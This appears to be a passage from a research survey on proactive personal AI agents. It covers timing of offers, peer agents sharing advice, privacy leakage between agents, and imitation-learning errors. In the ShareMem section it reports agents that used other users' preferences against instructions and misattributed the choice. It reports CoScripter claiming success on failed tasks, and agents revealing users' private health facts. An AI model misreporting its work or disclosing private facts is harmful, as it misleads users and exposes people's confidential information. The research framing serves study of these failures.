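If Coco learned only from reactions to its own offers, it would tend to become silent, because it would get evidence whenever it made an offer, right or wrong, but none when it stayed silent.

Suppose Coco offers to summarise a long report, and the user dismisses the offer because she is about to go into a meeting. After this happens twice more, Coco learns to stay silent when the user opens a long report. A week later she would like a summary, but Coco doesn't offer one. Users can correct an unwanted offer by dismissing it, but here she has no offer to accept, so the mistaken rule remains.

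Coco therefore also looks for missed opportunities to help. If the user asks for help while Coco is silent, Coco counts its silence as a mistake. A model also searches the record for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating an operation, getting stuck or turning to another AI tool. To count a missed opportunity, the model must find at least three supporting observations and an earlier moment when the need was already apparent.

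Shao and colleagues acknowledge that this search finds moments when a user might want help, but doesn't confirm that they do. For example, someone who repeats an operation may be practising it. LookOut had clearer evidence, since a user who read a message and then opened the calendar had almost certainly wanted the calendar. Coco offers many more kinds of help, so it is harder to tell from later behaviour whether the user would have welcomed a particular offer.

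### More help and more false alarms

Shao and colleagues tested the observer model on OSWorld-Persona, a benchmark they made from 108 recordings of long computer tasks. They described four imaginary users, ranging from one who likes to hand over repetitive work to one who wants to learn and welcomes help mainly when stuck. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, judged whether each user would want help at particular moments. The researchers kept a judgement only if the model repeated it twice more, and people reviewed the moments when it judged that a user would want help.

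The main measure was F1, which combines precision (here, the share of offers that the user wanted) and recall (the share of moments when she wanted help in which the agent offered it). The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an agent makes 10 offers, 6 of them welcome, and the user wanted help at 20 moments, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.3 and F1 is 0.4. An agent can't get a high F1 by making one welcome offer and then staying silent, because its recall would be close to zero.

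Adaptation raised F1 for all three models that the researchers tried, but it also raised the false-alarm rate, the share of moments when the user wanted no help but the agent offered it. These are the averages across the four imaginary users, with whichever way of learning gave each model the higher F1:

| Observer model | F1 before | F1 after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
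| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.19 | 0.48 | 5% | 25% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.18 | 0.43 | 9% | 13% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.12 | 0.35 | 4% | 22% |

Shao and colleagues describe the false-alarm rate as slightly higher after adaptation, but for Qwen-3.5-9B it rose fivefold. The adapted model's precision did improve, from 0.42 to 0.48, so they are right that it was not simply making more offers.

Whether adaptation would benefit a user depends on how often she wants help. Suppose Qwen-3.5-9B's average rates applied to someone who wants help at 50 moments out of 100. Adaptation would give her about 16 more welcome offers and 10 more false alarms, which most people would probably accept. For someone who wants help at only 10 moments out of 100, it would add about 3 welcome offers and 18 false alarms. She would benefit only if one welcome offer helped her more than about six false alarms bothered her.

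The results for individual users fit this pattern. With Qwen-3.5-9B, F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.52 and from 0.14 to 0.81 for the two users who wanted help most often. It stayed at 0.39 for the user who wanted help least often, and rose only from 0.18 to 0.21 for the remaining user. The 0.39 score is also unreliable, because the test had just 10 moments when that user would have welcomed help.

F1 does not count correct silences, so an agent that interrupts constantly can score well. Given how often each user wanted help, a program that always offered it would have an average F1 of 0.44, higher than two of the three models scored after adaptation. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is more informative here. Adaptation raised the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-9B from 65 per cent, no better than a program that never offered help, to 78 per cent. A program that always offered help would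 score 35 per cent.

All these figures depend on a language model's judgement of what imaginary users would want. In one comparison, Qwen-3.5-9B received the full description of each user instead of examples to learn from, and its F1 was only 0.39. The examples may have shown each user's limits more precisely. They may also have trained the observer model to reproduce quirks in Kimi-K2.6's judgement that no real user shares.

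### Ten people for a week

Shao and colleagues also had ten people use Coco for a week during their ordinary computer work. They counted a thumbs-up on a suggestion as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or a dismissed pop-up as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed need. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. All six participants who received no helpful suggestions on the first day received some later.

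The researchers call the score an F1 proxy because they could not observe every missed need. The score leaves out times when users wanted help but didn't ask for it. Suppose Coco makes five welcome offers and five unwelcome ones, and the user asks for help ten times. The score is 0.4. If the user's needs and Coco's offers are the same the next day but the user asks only twice, the score rises to 0.59, although Coco has not improved. The score can also be too low, because a pop-up that disappeared while the user was away from the screen counted as a false alarm.

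The study had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't adapt, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the participants' habits. One participant began using quiz questions regularly after Coco suggested them while she was studying, and Coco then became better at timing them. This was good for her, but it happened partly because her habits had changed to suit the program.

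*Proactive Service Agents* argues that a higher F1 for the timing of offers does not show that an agent benefits its users. It calls for measuring how much better off people are with an intervention than they would have been without it. Researchers could, for example, withhold some of Coco's offers at random and compare what happened next. If people finished just as quickly without the offers, even the ones they liked may have saved them little time.

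### Offers that come too early

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on a simulated phone whose user was also a language model. The simulated user has to move through the apps screen by screen, as a person would, while the assistant can read the data in all of them at once. In one example, a roommate writes that they are out of soap, and the user has a half-finished shopping list. A good assistant would offer to add soap to the list.

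While it observes, the assistant can only read information, wait or make a proposal. If the user accepts, the assistant gets full access to the apps and carries out the task. This removes the do-it threshold, because the assistant never acts without asking. But the user has to consider every proposal, and people who get too many may start approving them without reading them.

The researchers ran seven models on 143 tasks, four times each, with GPT-5-mini simulating the user. The table gives the results for five of the models.

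| Assistant | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

Claude and Gemini 3 Flash completed almost the same share of tasks, but Claude made proposals on a third fewer turns. Qwen, which may be small enough to run on a phone, made fairly acceptable proposals but often failed to carry them out. Even Claude was inconsistent, completing 61 per cent of the tasks at least once in four attempts but only 18 per cent all four times.

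Gemma made few proposals, and most of them came too early. In about 75 per cent of cases, the user put the proposal aside to look for more information, compared with 18 per cent for Claude. When an email arrived, the assistant received the full text, but the user saw only a shortened notification. An assistant could therefore correctly propose a meeting before the user knew why it was needed. Better models will still have to give users time to read the message, as LookOut's delay did.

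The acceptance rates also depend heavily on the simulated user. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini accepted 80 per cent of Claude's proposals and 71 per cent of GPT-5's. When Claude played the user, those figures fell to 50 and 35 per cent. Claude had the highest acceptance rate with all three simulated users, but Gemini 3 Flash completed fewer tasks than GPT-5 with one of them and more with another. Nathani and colleagues are therefore only partly right to report that the ranking of the assistants stayed the same. A real person may be stricter or more trusting than any of these models, and the simulation doesn't include tiredness or mood.

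Each task was also built around something useful for the assistant to propose, so none tested whether it would stay silent throughout, as it often should in everyday use. The researchers did add irrelevant notifications, up to six a minute, and the assistants did not make noticeably more proposals.

### Preparing before interrupting

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Zhou, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Alibaba that relies on phone notifications to detect when its user might need help. Users give it permission app by app, so it observes less than Coco does from screenshots. Notifications often arrive when something needs attention, such as a cancelled flight or a payment deadline, but they show only what each app includes in them.

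The agent groups related notifications into what the report calls affairs. A cancelled flight is an event, the trip is an affair that may last for days, and finding another flight is a task. Grouping notifications by trip lets the agent connect the cancellation with a hotel booking and a meeting the next morning, even if those details arrived in different apps a week earlier.

For each possible task, the agent considers how urgent it is, what would happen if nobody did it, how good the evidence is and how much effort it would save the user. It then proposes the task immediately, puts it on a to-do list for later, or drops it. The to-do list is useful for tasks that don't justify an interruption. Suppose an entry has a value of 0.3 if the user wants the task done, since she may see it late, and -0.05 if she doesn't. By Horvitz's rule, the agent should add the entry whenever the probability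 that she wants the task done is above about 0.14. According to the *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026), participants at the 2026 workshop took a similar view and thought an agent should decide whether to intervene, what form its help takes and how much to leave to the user.

The agent can also do low-risk work before it interrupts. After a flight cancellation, it can look up other flights and trains, compare travel times and check them against the user's calendar. The user then receives options instead of a reminder that her flight is cancelled. The agent must still ask before it books, pays or sends a message. It records whether she approves, changes, rejects or ignores each proposal, and uses this to adjust when it makes later ones and how much it does by itself.

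Zhou and colleagues report that the agent completed 92.2 per cent of more than 400 benchmark tasks on real phones. Those tasks came with instructions, so the result does not measure how well the agent chooses when to offer help. The researchers call the proactive part an initial exploration and do not report how many of its proposals users wanted or how many needs it missed.

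## What do agents gain and risk by comparing notes?

An agent that learns from only one person has little to go on at first (the cold start problem), and it can predict only actions it has seen that person perform. If its user has never forwarded a message to the accounts department, the agent won't suggest forwarding an invoice there, even if everyone else in the office does so. *Collaborative Interface Agents*, by Lashkari, Metral and Maes, tries to solve both problems by letting the agent query other people's agents, which may already have the experience it lacks.

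### How one agent asks another

The agent first looks in its own memory for similar cases. If it finds too few to predict confidently, it sends a description of the situation to other agents. Each checks its own user's record and can reply with a predicted action and a confidence level. It can also ignore the request, for instance because it has no good prediction or because the requesting agent has been of little help in the past. The agents must describe messages in the same terms, so the researchers assumed a shared vocabulary for each kind of work, such as mail or scheduling.

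The agent then weighs the replies by trust, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well each peer has predicted its user's actions before. It keeps a separate trust value for each class of situation, since a colleague's agent may be an excellent guide to mailing lists and useless for personal messages. For each suggested action, it multiplies the trust in each peer that suggested it by that peer's confidence, and adds the results. Here is an invented example with three peers:

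| Peer | Prediction | Trust | Confidence | Trust × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent | File | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Ben's agent | Delete | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Carla's agent | Delete | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Deleting scores 0.60 and filing 0.54, so the agent predicts that its user would delete the message. It adopts the confidence of the most confident peer that suggested deleting, which is 0.9, regardless of how much it trusts that peer. If the user had set her do-it threshold for deletions at 0.85, the agent would delete the message on the advice of two peers with mediocre records. Lashkari and colleagues were looking for better ways to combine trust and confidence. For example, multiplying the confidence of Ben's agent by the trust in it would give 0.45, so the user's agent would only suggest deleting the message.

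Finally, the agent waits to see what its user does. It raises its trust in a peer that was right and lowers its trust in one that was wrong, making a larger change if the peer was confident. The researchers describe trust as the probability that a peer's prediction will match the user's action, but the updates don't quite produce that probability. If right and wrong predictions move trust equally far, a peer that is right 60 per cent of the time will gain more trust than it loses, and its trust score will eventually get close to 1.

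An agent can also test peers before it needs their help by asking about past situations where it already has a record of what its user did. The peers cannot tell these tests from real requests. The agent can instead ask a peer it trusts to recommend another.

### Calvin and Hobbes

The researchers tested this on three days of mail, about 100 messages each, from two graduate students in their own group, whom they called Calvin and Hobbes. Hobbes's agent was experienced, while Calvin's started with an empty memory and, on its own, needed about 40 examples to make suggestions consistently. When Calvin's agent could ask Hobbes's, it made accurate and confident predictions from the start, and its confidence in correct suggestions was always higher than when it worked alone.

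The higher confidence is only weak evidence that the new agent's predictions improved. A new agent that adopts a more experienced agent's prediction also adopts its confidence, so the new agent's confidence would rise even if the advice were bad. The paper plots confidence over time but doesn't count how many suggestions were right and wrong.

The two students also had similar habits. Both filed messages from a music mailing list called "bpm" to read later, and both read and then deleted mail from other lists. They handled personal messages differently: Hobbes deleted them after reading, while Calvin filed them. Separate trust values should help, because Calvin's agent could learn to follow Hobbes's agent on mailing lists and ignore it on personal mail. But Calvin also deleted subscription requests sent to the bpm list, while Hobbes filed everything from it. If the agents treated all mailing-list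 messages as one class, Calvin's agent would trust Hobbes's agent as much on subscription requests, where its advice was wrong, as on ordinary bpm messages.

The test shows that an agent can skip much of its cold start if it has access to a peer whose user behaves like its own. It doesn't show how often a stranger's agent would be such a peer. It also provides little evidence about whether trust values would identify the right peer among many, because Calvin's agent had only one peer to ask.

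### The same folder for different reasons

Even a peer agent whose predictions have always been right can start to give bad advice. Suppose Nadia and Tom work for the same company, receive the same notices from a software supplier, and file them all unread. Nadia has to keep the notices for an annual audit. Tom's team doesn't use the software, so he only wants them out of his inbox. Tom's agent is new, so it asks Nadia's agent, which predicts filing with 0.95 confidence.

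Suppose Tom's agent starts with a trust of 0.5 in Nadia's agent, and each prediction changes that trust by a tenth of the prediction's confidence, so a confidence of 0.95 changes it by 0.095. After six correct predictions, trust reaches its maximum of 1 and stays there for months. Then Tom's team installs the software, and he gets a notice about a security flaw that he needs to fix that day. Nadia's agent again predicts filing with a confidence of 0.95, which is still correct for Nadia.

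If Tom's agent only makes suggestions, he will reject this one, and trust will fall to 0.905. It will take six such mistakes to bring trust below its starting value. If the agent files the notices itself, Tom may not see the warning, and then the agent gets no evidence that his needs have changed.

Tom's own record would have misled the agent too, since all his earlier notices went into the folder. But his record will change once he starts reading the notices, whereas Nadia's agent will give the same answer as long as she has audits to prepare for.

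Nadia's agent could send her reason with its prediction. A language model could then work out that the reason doesn't apply to Tom. This would make the advice safer to use, but it would also disclose more about Nadia. In another case, the reason for keeping some messages might be sensitive, such as a lawsuit or an illness.

### Questions, pools and updates

When an agent asks a peer for advice, each discloses a little about its user. The request describes a message the asking agent's user has received, perhaps including the sender and subject, and goes to every agent consulted. The reply reveals a habit of the peer's user, such as that Nadia deletes mail from the head of her department. Because the peer can't tell whether the message is real, an inquisitive colleague could invent messages to find out how Nadia would treat them.

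Another way is to pool everyone's training data and learn from all of it. Mitchell and colleagues, who built CAP, expected this to reduce learning time in proportion to the number of users. Ten people with fifteen meetings a week each would accumulate CAP's 180 training examples in little more than a week, instead of twelve. However, this works only for routines that all ten people share. An agent can use anyone's calendar to learn how long the department's seminars last, but it needs Nadia's to learn when she likes to have lunch. The share of routines that are personal can be large, since LongNAP improved much less with training on other people's phone records than on its own user's.

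Pooling also reveals the most, because whoever runs the pool has everybody's records. Users can control the disclosure more easily when they decide what to contribute. MIT News described two early services from Maes's group, HOMR for music and Webhound for web pages, which compared users' tastes and based recommendations on the tastes of the most similar people. Users filled in a survey or, with Webhound, could submit their bookmarks. A pooled calendar would contain much more than its owner's tastes, including the names of people who had never agreed to take part.

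Federated learning avoids collecting the records, and phone keyboards are its best-known use. Each phone receives a copy of a shared model that suggests the next word, trains it on what the owner types, and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A server averages the changes from many phones and distributes the improved model. The typed text stays on the phone, but the changes still depend on it. If someone often types an unusual surname, their phone's changes will make the model more likely to suggest it, and anyone who could examine those changes separately might be able to detect this. Averaging over thousands of phones makes one person's contribution much harder to find.

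*FederatedSkill* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents, whose skills are written procedures for tasks such as cleaning up a spreadsheet. Each user's agent improves its skills on the user's own machine and uploads only the edits, because a full record of the work may contain private web pages or confidential figures. A server uses these edits to improve the skills of other users' agents, with some adaptation to each. *FederatedSkill* claims that this eliminates the leaks that come from uploading full records. But if an edit mentions a client's name, the name still goes to the server, and a written edit is easier to read than a change in a model's weights and can't be averaged with a thousand others.

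### Borrowing procedures without preferences

Other designers accept the risk of full records because agents can learn more from them. In *SkillClaw*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected complete sessions, including the user's requests, the agent's actions, any error messages and the final answer. They argue that the final answer often doesn't show why a task failed. For example, if an agent passed a date to a program in the wrong format, only the intermediate steps would show it.

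Their six-day trial had eight simulated users. Each night, a language model grouped the day's sessions by the skill involved and compared successes with failures. It then revised the skill, wrote a new one or made no change. The system tried each revision on relevant tasks from that day and passed it on to all users only if it did better than the existing version. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shared skills can't get worse over time. That depends on whether the overnight tests represent everyone's work, since a revision that helps seven users may harm the eighth. They also count it as an advantage that users don't notice any of this, but people should surely know when complete records of their work leave their machines.

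Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tried to distinguish between what one user's agent can usefully borrow from others and what it should not borrow. Their system, ShareMem, shares procedures but keeps preferences private. For example, a shared procedure for ordering a drink might tell an agent to look up the user's preferred temperature, place the order and check it. The agent finds that temperature in its own user's memory. The language model that writes the procedures is instructed to replace names, prices, addresses and preferences with placeholders.

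The researchers tested ShareMem on 771 tasks involving deliveries, local services and travel for 56 benchmark users. These are the results with the model Qwen 3.6-27B, averaged over three attempts:

| What the agent could consult | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No long-term memory | 7.0% |
| Its user's preferences | 26.9% |
| Its user's preferences and past procedures | 26.9% |
| The same, plus other users' procedures (ShareMem) | 29.1% |
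| The same as ShareMem, plus other users' preferences | 25.9% |

With one model, the user's own preferences raised the score by about 20 points, and other people's procedures added about 2 more. With the three other models, sharing procedures added between 1 and 2.5 points. For all four models, the average was worse when preferences were shared as well than it was with ShareMem.

Agents gained more from other users when their own memory held less relevant experience. In a test on recorded web pages, Hu and colleagues divided the same examples among 20 simulated users in different ways. When an agent's own user had no experience of the website, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 4.1 percentage points. The gain was 1.3 points when the user had relevant experience for about half the tasks, and it disappeared when they had it for nearly all of them. This fits what Lashkari and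 colleagues expected in 1994, that other agents are most useful at the start and when something new comes up.

The examples in that test were demonstrations by people. When the researchers replaced them with the agents' own attempts, including the unsuccessful steps, the advantage of sharing fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. This limitation is serious because personal agents in everyday use would mostly have their own attempts to share. SkillClaw's overnight checks address the same problem, but they take extra computing time.

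Hu and colleagues also examined why sharing preferences did harm. The agents received other users' preferences labeled as someone else's, with instructions not to let them override the current user's. Some agents used them anyway. One user's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but another user had ordered the same drink hot. The agent ordered it hot and attributed the choice to the first user's own earlier preference. Another agent booked business class for someone who should have flown economy, because a different user preferred business class.

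Mistakes of this kind accounted for about 3.4 per cent of the failed tasks in which the agent had received other people's preferences. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers counted a case only if the language model that did the first screening confirmed it three times in a row. With one model, Gemma 4-26B, the figure for programming tasks was almost 11 per cent.

ShareMem prevents these mistakes by blocking an agent's access to other users' stored preferences. It can't prevent the mistake in Tom's case, where filing the notice was itself the borrowed procedure. The tests also don't measure how often a private detail remains in a shared procedure despite the instruction to remove it.

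### Leaks without an attacker

When several users' memories are in one store, a search for one user's information can return another's. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments called MemLeak, in which simulated users' information reached other users this way. Keeping separate stores, or checking who owns each entry before the agent uses it, blocked the leak. *AIM* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels each memory as private or shared. Other users' searches always exclude the private ones, but a memory wrongly labelled as shared can still leak. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) cites work showing that shared memory can leak through ordinary, well-meant use, without an attack.

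Separate stores don't help if an agent gives information away in conversation. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight models on more than 300 invented scenarios. In one, David's agent and Emma's agent arrange joint workouts. David has a heart condition, and Emma is secretly training for a triathlon. The agents have to find an activity that suits both people without revealing either fact. Another model read the conversations and judged whether the agents had stated each private fact, hinted at it or withheld it.

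Without any instructions about privacy, agents acting for different people stated or hinted at 14 to 29 per cent of the private facts on average, depending on the model. The rate was 40 to 67 per cent when several agents working for the same person passed information to one another. For example, a health agent might mention a diagnosis to the social agent that talks to the user's friends.

Wang and Jiang then gave the agents privacy rules and vague phrases to use in place of private facts. The agents stated far fewer of those facts outright. But in conversations between different users' agents, the overall leakage rate rose because the agents hinted more. An agent that would otherwise have said nothing about its user's diet might mention "some health considerations". The researchers conclude that it may be better to tell agents to leave a subject out than to teach them a discreet way to mention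 it.

That is sensible advice when the subject is irrelevant to the task, but the increase in the leakage rate may not mean that users were worse off. The rate counts a hint and a full disclosure equally, although most people would much rather have a friend hear about "health considerations" than about chemotherapy. A hint can also be very similar to an acceptable phrase. In a scenario about a hike, the agent is allowed to mention health considerations that limit activity, but saying that the user has medical reasons for lighter activity counts as a partial leak.

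### What calendar agents disclose

Scheduling agents can't find a common time without revealing something about when their users are free. The MIT scheduling agents of 1992 gave the organiser's agent a rating for every possible time. Language models can also reveal why a user is busy. *AgentCrypt* (2025) gives the example of an agent that turns down a time because of "a meeting with Dr. Smith", when it only needed to say that the time was unavailable.

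*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured what such agents disclose and how good their schedules are. Five agents each managed a private calendar with 16 slots and had to arrange five meetings of three participants each, one after another. The calendars were already fairly full, so the agents often had to move existing appointments. In half of the 90 tasks, some appointments were more disruptive to move than others. Many appointments also had sensitive descriptions that only the agent managing that calendar could read, such as an intake session at an eating disorder clinic.

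In CalBench, seven language models scheduled between 77 and 93 per cent of their meetings, and no private description leaked. This looks much better than Wang and Jiang's results, but leaks were less likely in CalBench because its agents had instructions not to share such details and didn't need them to find a free slot. David's agent, in contrast, has to choose a workout that is safe for his heart.

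The agents revealed when their users were busy. After each meeting, the researchers asked every agent how its beliefs about the other calendars had changed, and counted the changes that made those beliefs more accurate. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro leaked more than four times as much as Llama 4 Maverick in the tasks with unequal costs. The figures are probably too low, since a separate model that read the messages found more leakage than the agents reported.

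Zou and colleagues also ran simpler scheduling programs that exchange fixed types of message. One told the organiser how inconvenient it would be to use each slot, and scheduled all the meetings. Another, set for maximum privacy, leaked nothing but scheduled fewer than half of them.

The language models' results show that it matters which information an agent withholds. GPT-5.4 Mini leaked relatively little in the tasks with unequal costs, but it divided the burden least fairly. Its own users bore needless costs two and a half times as high as those of the next worst model's users. It offered times and reported availability about as often as the others did, but it mentioned costs or constraints in only 6 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for the other models. The other agents therefore had little reason to avoid the appointments that were hardest for its users to move. The instructions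 prohibited sharing exact costs and allowed only general remarks about difficulty, and GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed them more strictly than the other models did. Llama 4 Maverick had the same instructions, yet it leaked the least and divided the burden most fairly, so an agent can protect its user's calendar and still make clear that an appointment is hard to move.

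## Why can an agent copy behaviour and still miss the intention?

Tom's own record would have misled his agent about the security notice even without advice from Nadia's agent, because a record of what someone did usually fits several intentions.

### Six messages from a bank

Suppose a new agent first sees its user archive six messages from her bank without opening them. All six advertise loans or credit cards, and all arrive in March, when she is busy. She may be following the rule "archive this sender", "archive promotions" or "archive everything this month". Then, still in March, the bank warns her that someone may have used her card fraudulently. An agent that had learned the first or third rule would archive the warning.

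| Next message | Archive this sender | Archive promotions | Archive everything this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card offer from the bank, March | Archive | Archive | Archive |
| Fraud warning from the bank, March | Archive | Leave | Archive |
| Sale offer from a shop, April | Leave | Archive | Leave |
| Question from a colleague, March | Leave | Leave | Archive |

The six old messages can't show which rule is right, because all three rules give the right answer for all six. If a designer held back two of the messages to test the agent, each rule would score 100 per cent. If the rules were equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely after six messages, and six hundred more card offers in March would not change that.

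The agent can be confident without knowing which rule she is following. By the MIT formula, its confidence that she will archive the warning could be as high as 1, since the five nearest cases all come from the same sender and she archived every one. That much confidence is reasonable for a seventh card offer, which she would archive under any of the rules, but not for the warning, where the answer depends on the rule. The agent would learn more from seeing what she does with one shop's sale offer in April than from any number of further card offers.

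A language model would probably leave the warning in the inbox, because it has general knowledge about banks and fraud. *From Weights to Words* (2026) found that language models asked to explain a choice in text reliably give reasonable explanations that suit the subject. This helps rule out silly explanations, but several reasonable ones may remain. If the bank announces a higher overdraft fee, some people who archive its offers would want to see the announcement and others wouldn't. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) describes the same difficulty for household robots. Someone who demonstrates how to prepare an apple may show several patterns at once, so no single demonstration settles which preference matters.

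### Programs written from examples

Researchers met this ambiguity early in programming by demonstration, where a person does a task a few times and software writes a program to do the rest. *Eager* (Cypher, 1991) describes such a program for Apple's HyperCard, an application that stored information on stacks of linked cards. Eager watched for repetition without the user having to switch it on. When it found two similar actions, it treated everything between them as one round of a loop and checked whether the next round followed the same pattern.

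In one of Cypher's examples, a user copies the subject lines of messages. The first subject, "Trial info", is words 2 and 3 of its line, and the second, "Some more good ideas", is words 2 to 5. Eager inferred that the user was copying from the second word to the end of the line. It then highlighted in green what it predicted the user would select next. Once users were satisfied with the highlighting, they could click an icon to have Eager finish the task.

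The highlighting made the next step easy to check but couldn't show where the program would stop. A user who wanted to delete the documents in one folder could see each deletion correctly highlighted, hand over the task, and lose every document on the disk. Eager avoided this by stopping at the end of the smallest group it recognised, such as one stack of cards. In the bank example, highlighting the archive button for a seventh card offer would look right whichever of the three rules the agent had learned.

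Cypher reported a study in which seven people each did three repetitive tasks without any explanation of Eager. They carried out 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17. Three of the seven clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, before they could tell from the highlighting whether Eager had the right pattern. All of them were uncomfortable about giving up control, so Cypher added backup copies and a mode that paused before each step. Eager's success also depended on its narrow scope, which excluded tasks that involve a decision, such as deleting the addresses of people who are no longer friends.

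By 2008, programming by demonstration (PBD) had produced many research papers but no widely used product. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) drew lessons from three systems she had helped to build. Users would rarely give more than a handful of examples, and infinitely many programs might fit them. One system, SMARTedit, kept track of the possible programs and used each new example to eliminate some. A user's slip in a single example could eliminate all of them, and the user then had to start again.

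Another system, CoScripter, replayed tasks on websites. One wrong step usually made the rest of the task go wrong, but CoScripter still reported success, and few users watched closely enough to notice. The third, Sheepdog, learned computer maintenance from experts. Administrators worried that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau observed that 99 per cent accuracy would not reassure them if the other 1 per cent could be destructive.

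Lau blamed poor usability more than poor prediction. Users wanted to read what a system had inferred and correct it without giving more demonstrations. She relied on user studies and informal comments and gave no figures. The bank example supports her, though, because someone who reads "archive everything from this sender" can spot the mistake before the fraud warning arrives.

### When more information makes copying worse

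A more detailed record can make an agent less likely to find the right rule. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed this effect in imitation learning, where a program learns from demonstrations to do what an expert would do. Suppose a program learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program can predict braking accurately from the light. But when it drives the car itself, it waits for the light before braking, and the light only comes on once it brakes. A program trained on the same video with the dashboard covered has to learn when to brake from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

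The researchers tested this on two simulated control problems and three Atari games. They trained identical neural networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave some of them the demonstrator's previous action. In the Atari games, this appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted new demonstrations almost perfectly. When the networks took control, those with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the demonstrator's actions better but played worse.

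de Haan and colleagues also pointed to results that Wang and colleagues had obtained with simulated driving in the video game GTA V. One program had access to the car's past positions and the other did not.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
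| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision figures varied a lot between runs, but the program that better predicted the recorded driving clearly drove worse. People usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so a program can predict them well by repeating their last action. This works only while a person is there to start each new action.

A mail agent could make the same mistake. People often archive several messages in a row, so "she archived the previous message" may predict whether she archives the next one better than anything in the message itself. Once the agent does the archiving, each message it archives makes it more likely to archive the next, and it may end up archiving the fraud warning too. LongNAP can draw on this kind of pattern because it predicts from a person's last 16 actions. Its published tests can't show whether it makes this mistake, because they scored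 its predictions while the person remained in control.

De Haan and colleagues propose experimenting as a remedy. They trained a network that could work with any selection of the available details, then let it try different selections in the game and keep those that scored well. On the two control problems, tens of attempts were enough to find the details that mattered. They also tried asking an expert about the situations in which different selections led to the most disagreement over what to do, which helped on the control problems but not in the Atari games. A mail agent has no game score to learn from, so it would have to ask its user, preferably about a message for which the possible rules give different answers.

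### How one mistake leads to another

An agent's accuracy on recorded behaviour can also overstate how well it will perform, because its own actions affect what happens next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total loss from small errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose an agent copies each step correctly 99 per cent of the time, as long as it is in the kind of situation its user has shown it. If it can recover from every mistake, it will get an average of half a step wrong in a 50-step task. But suppose its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets everything wrong from then on. A mistake at the first step then spoils all 50 steps, a mistake at the second spoils 49, and so on. If *ε* is the error rate and *T* the number of steps, the expected number of wrong steps is at most:

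*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *ε* × *T* × (*T* + 1) ÷ 2

At a 1 per cent error rate, an agent would average about 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step task and 11 in a 50-step task, which is about twenty times as many in a task five times as long.

Filing mail is fairly safe from compounding errors, because a misfiled message rarely changes what arrives next. Booking a trip is riskier, since an agent that gets the flight date wrong may go on to book the wrong hotel nights. Errors build up much more slowly if the agent can get back on course within a few steps.

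In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed letting the program make its own mistakes during training. Their method, DAgger, lets the program act and records the situations it gets into. An expert then gives the right action for each one, and the program trains on these answers together with all the earlier examples. DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. For a personal agent, the expert is the user. She would have to explain, for example, what to do about a hotel booked for the wrong night, a mistake she might never have made herself. This is the kind of effort that learning by observation was meant to save.

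According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), an imitating program's errors can grow exponentially in continuous control, such as moving a robot's arm, but the problem is milder when the program chooses among separate actions, as mail and calendar agents do. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggests that errors build up mainly because the program cannot represent what the expert is doing, and less because it has too few examples. If that is right, more demonstrations of the same kind won't help much.

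*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models make more mistakes when the text they are working from contains their own earlier mistakes. Telling them to check their work did not fully solve this. Removing older steps from the text helped, but that is possible only if the task doesn't depend on those steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that they tend either to do fine or to go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. A user who has seen an agent complete several long tasks therefore has limited reason to trust it with the next one.

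### Working back from actions to aims

An agent could instead try to infer what its user wants and work out how to achieve it. If it correctly infers that she wants to avoid advertising, it can deal with a fraud warning even though it has never seen her handle one. But an agent can infer too narrow a goal. *GIFT* (2026) gives the example of a robot learning from demonstrations to pack a bag for an art class, which may learn to pack a paintbrush when the person wanted it to pack art supplies.

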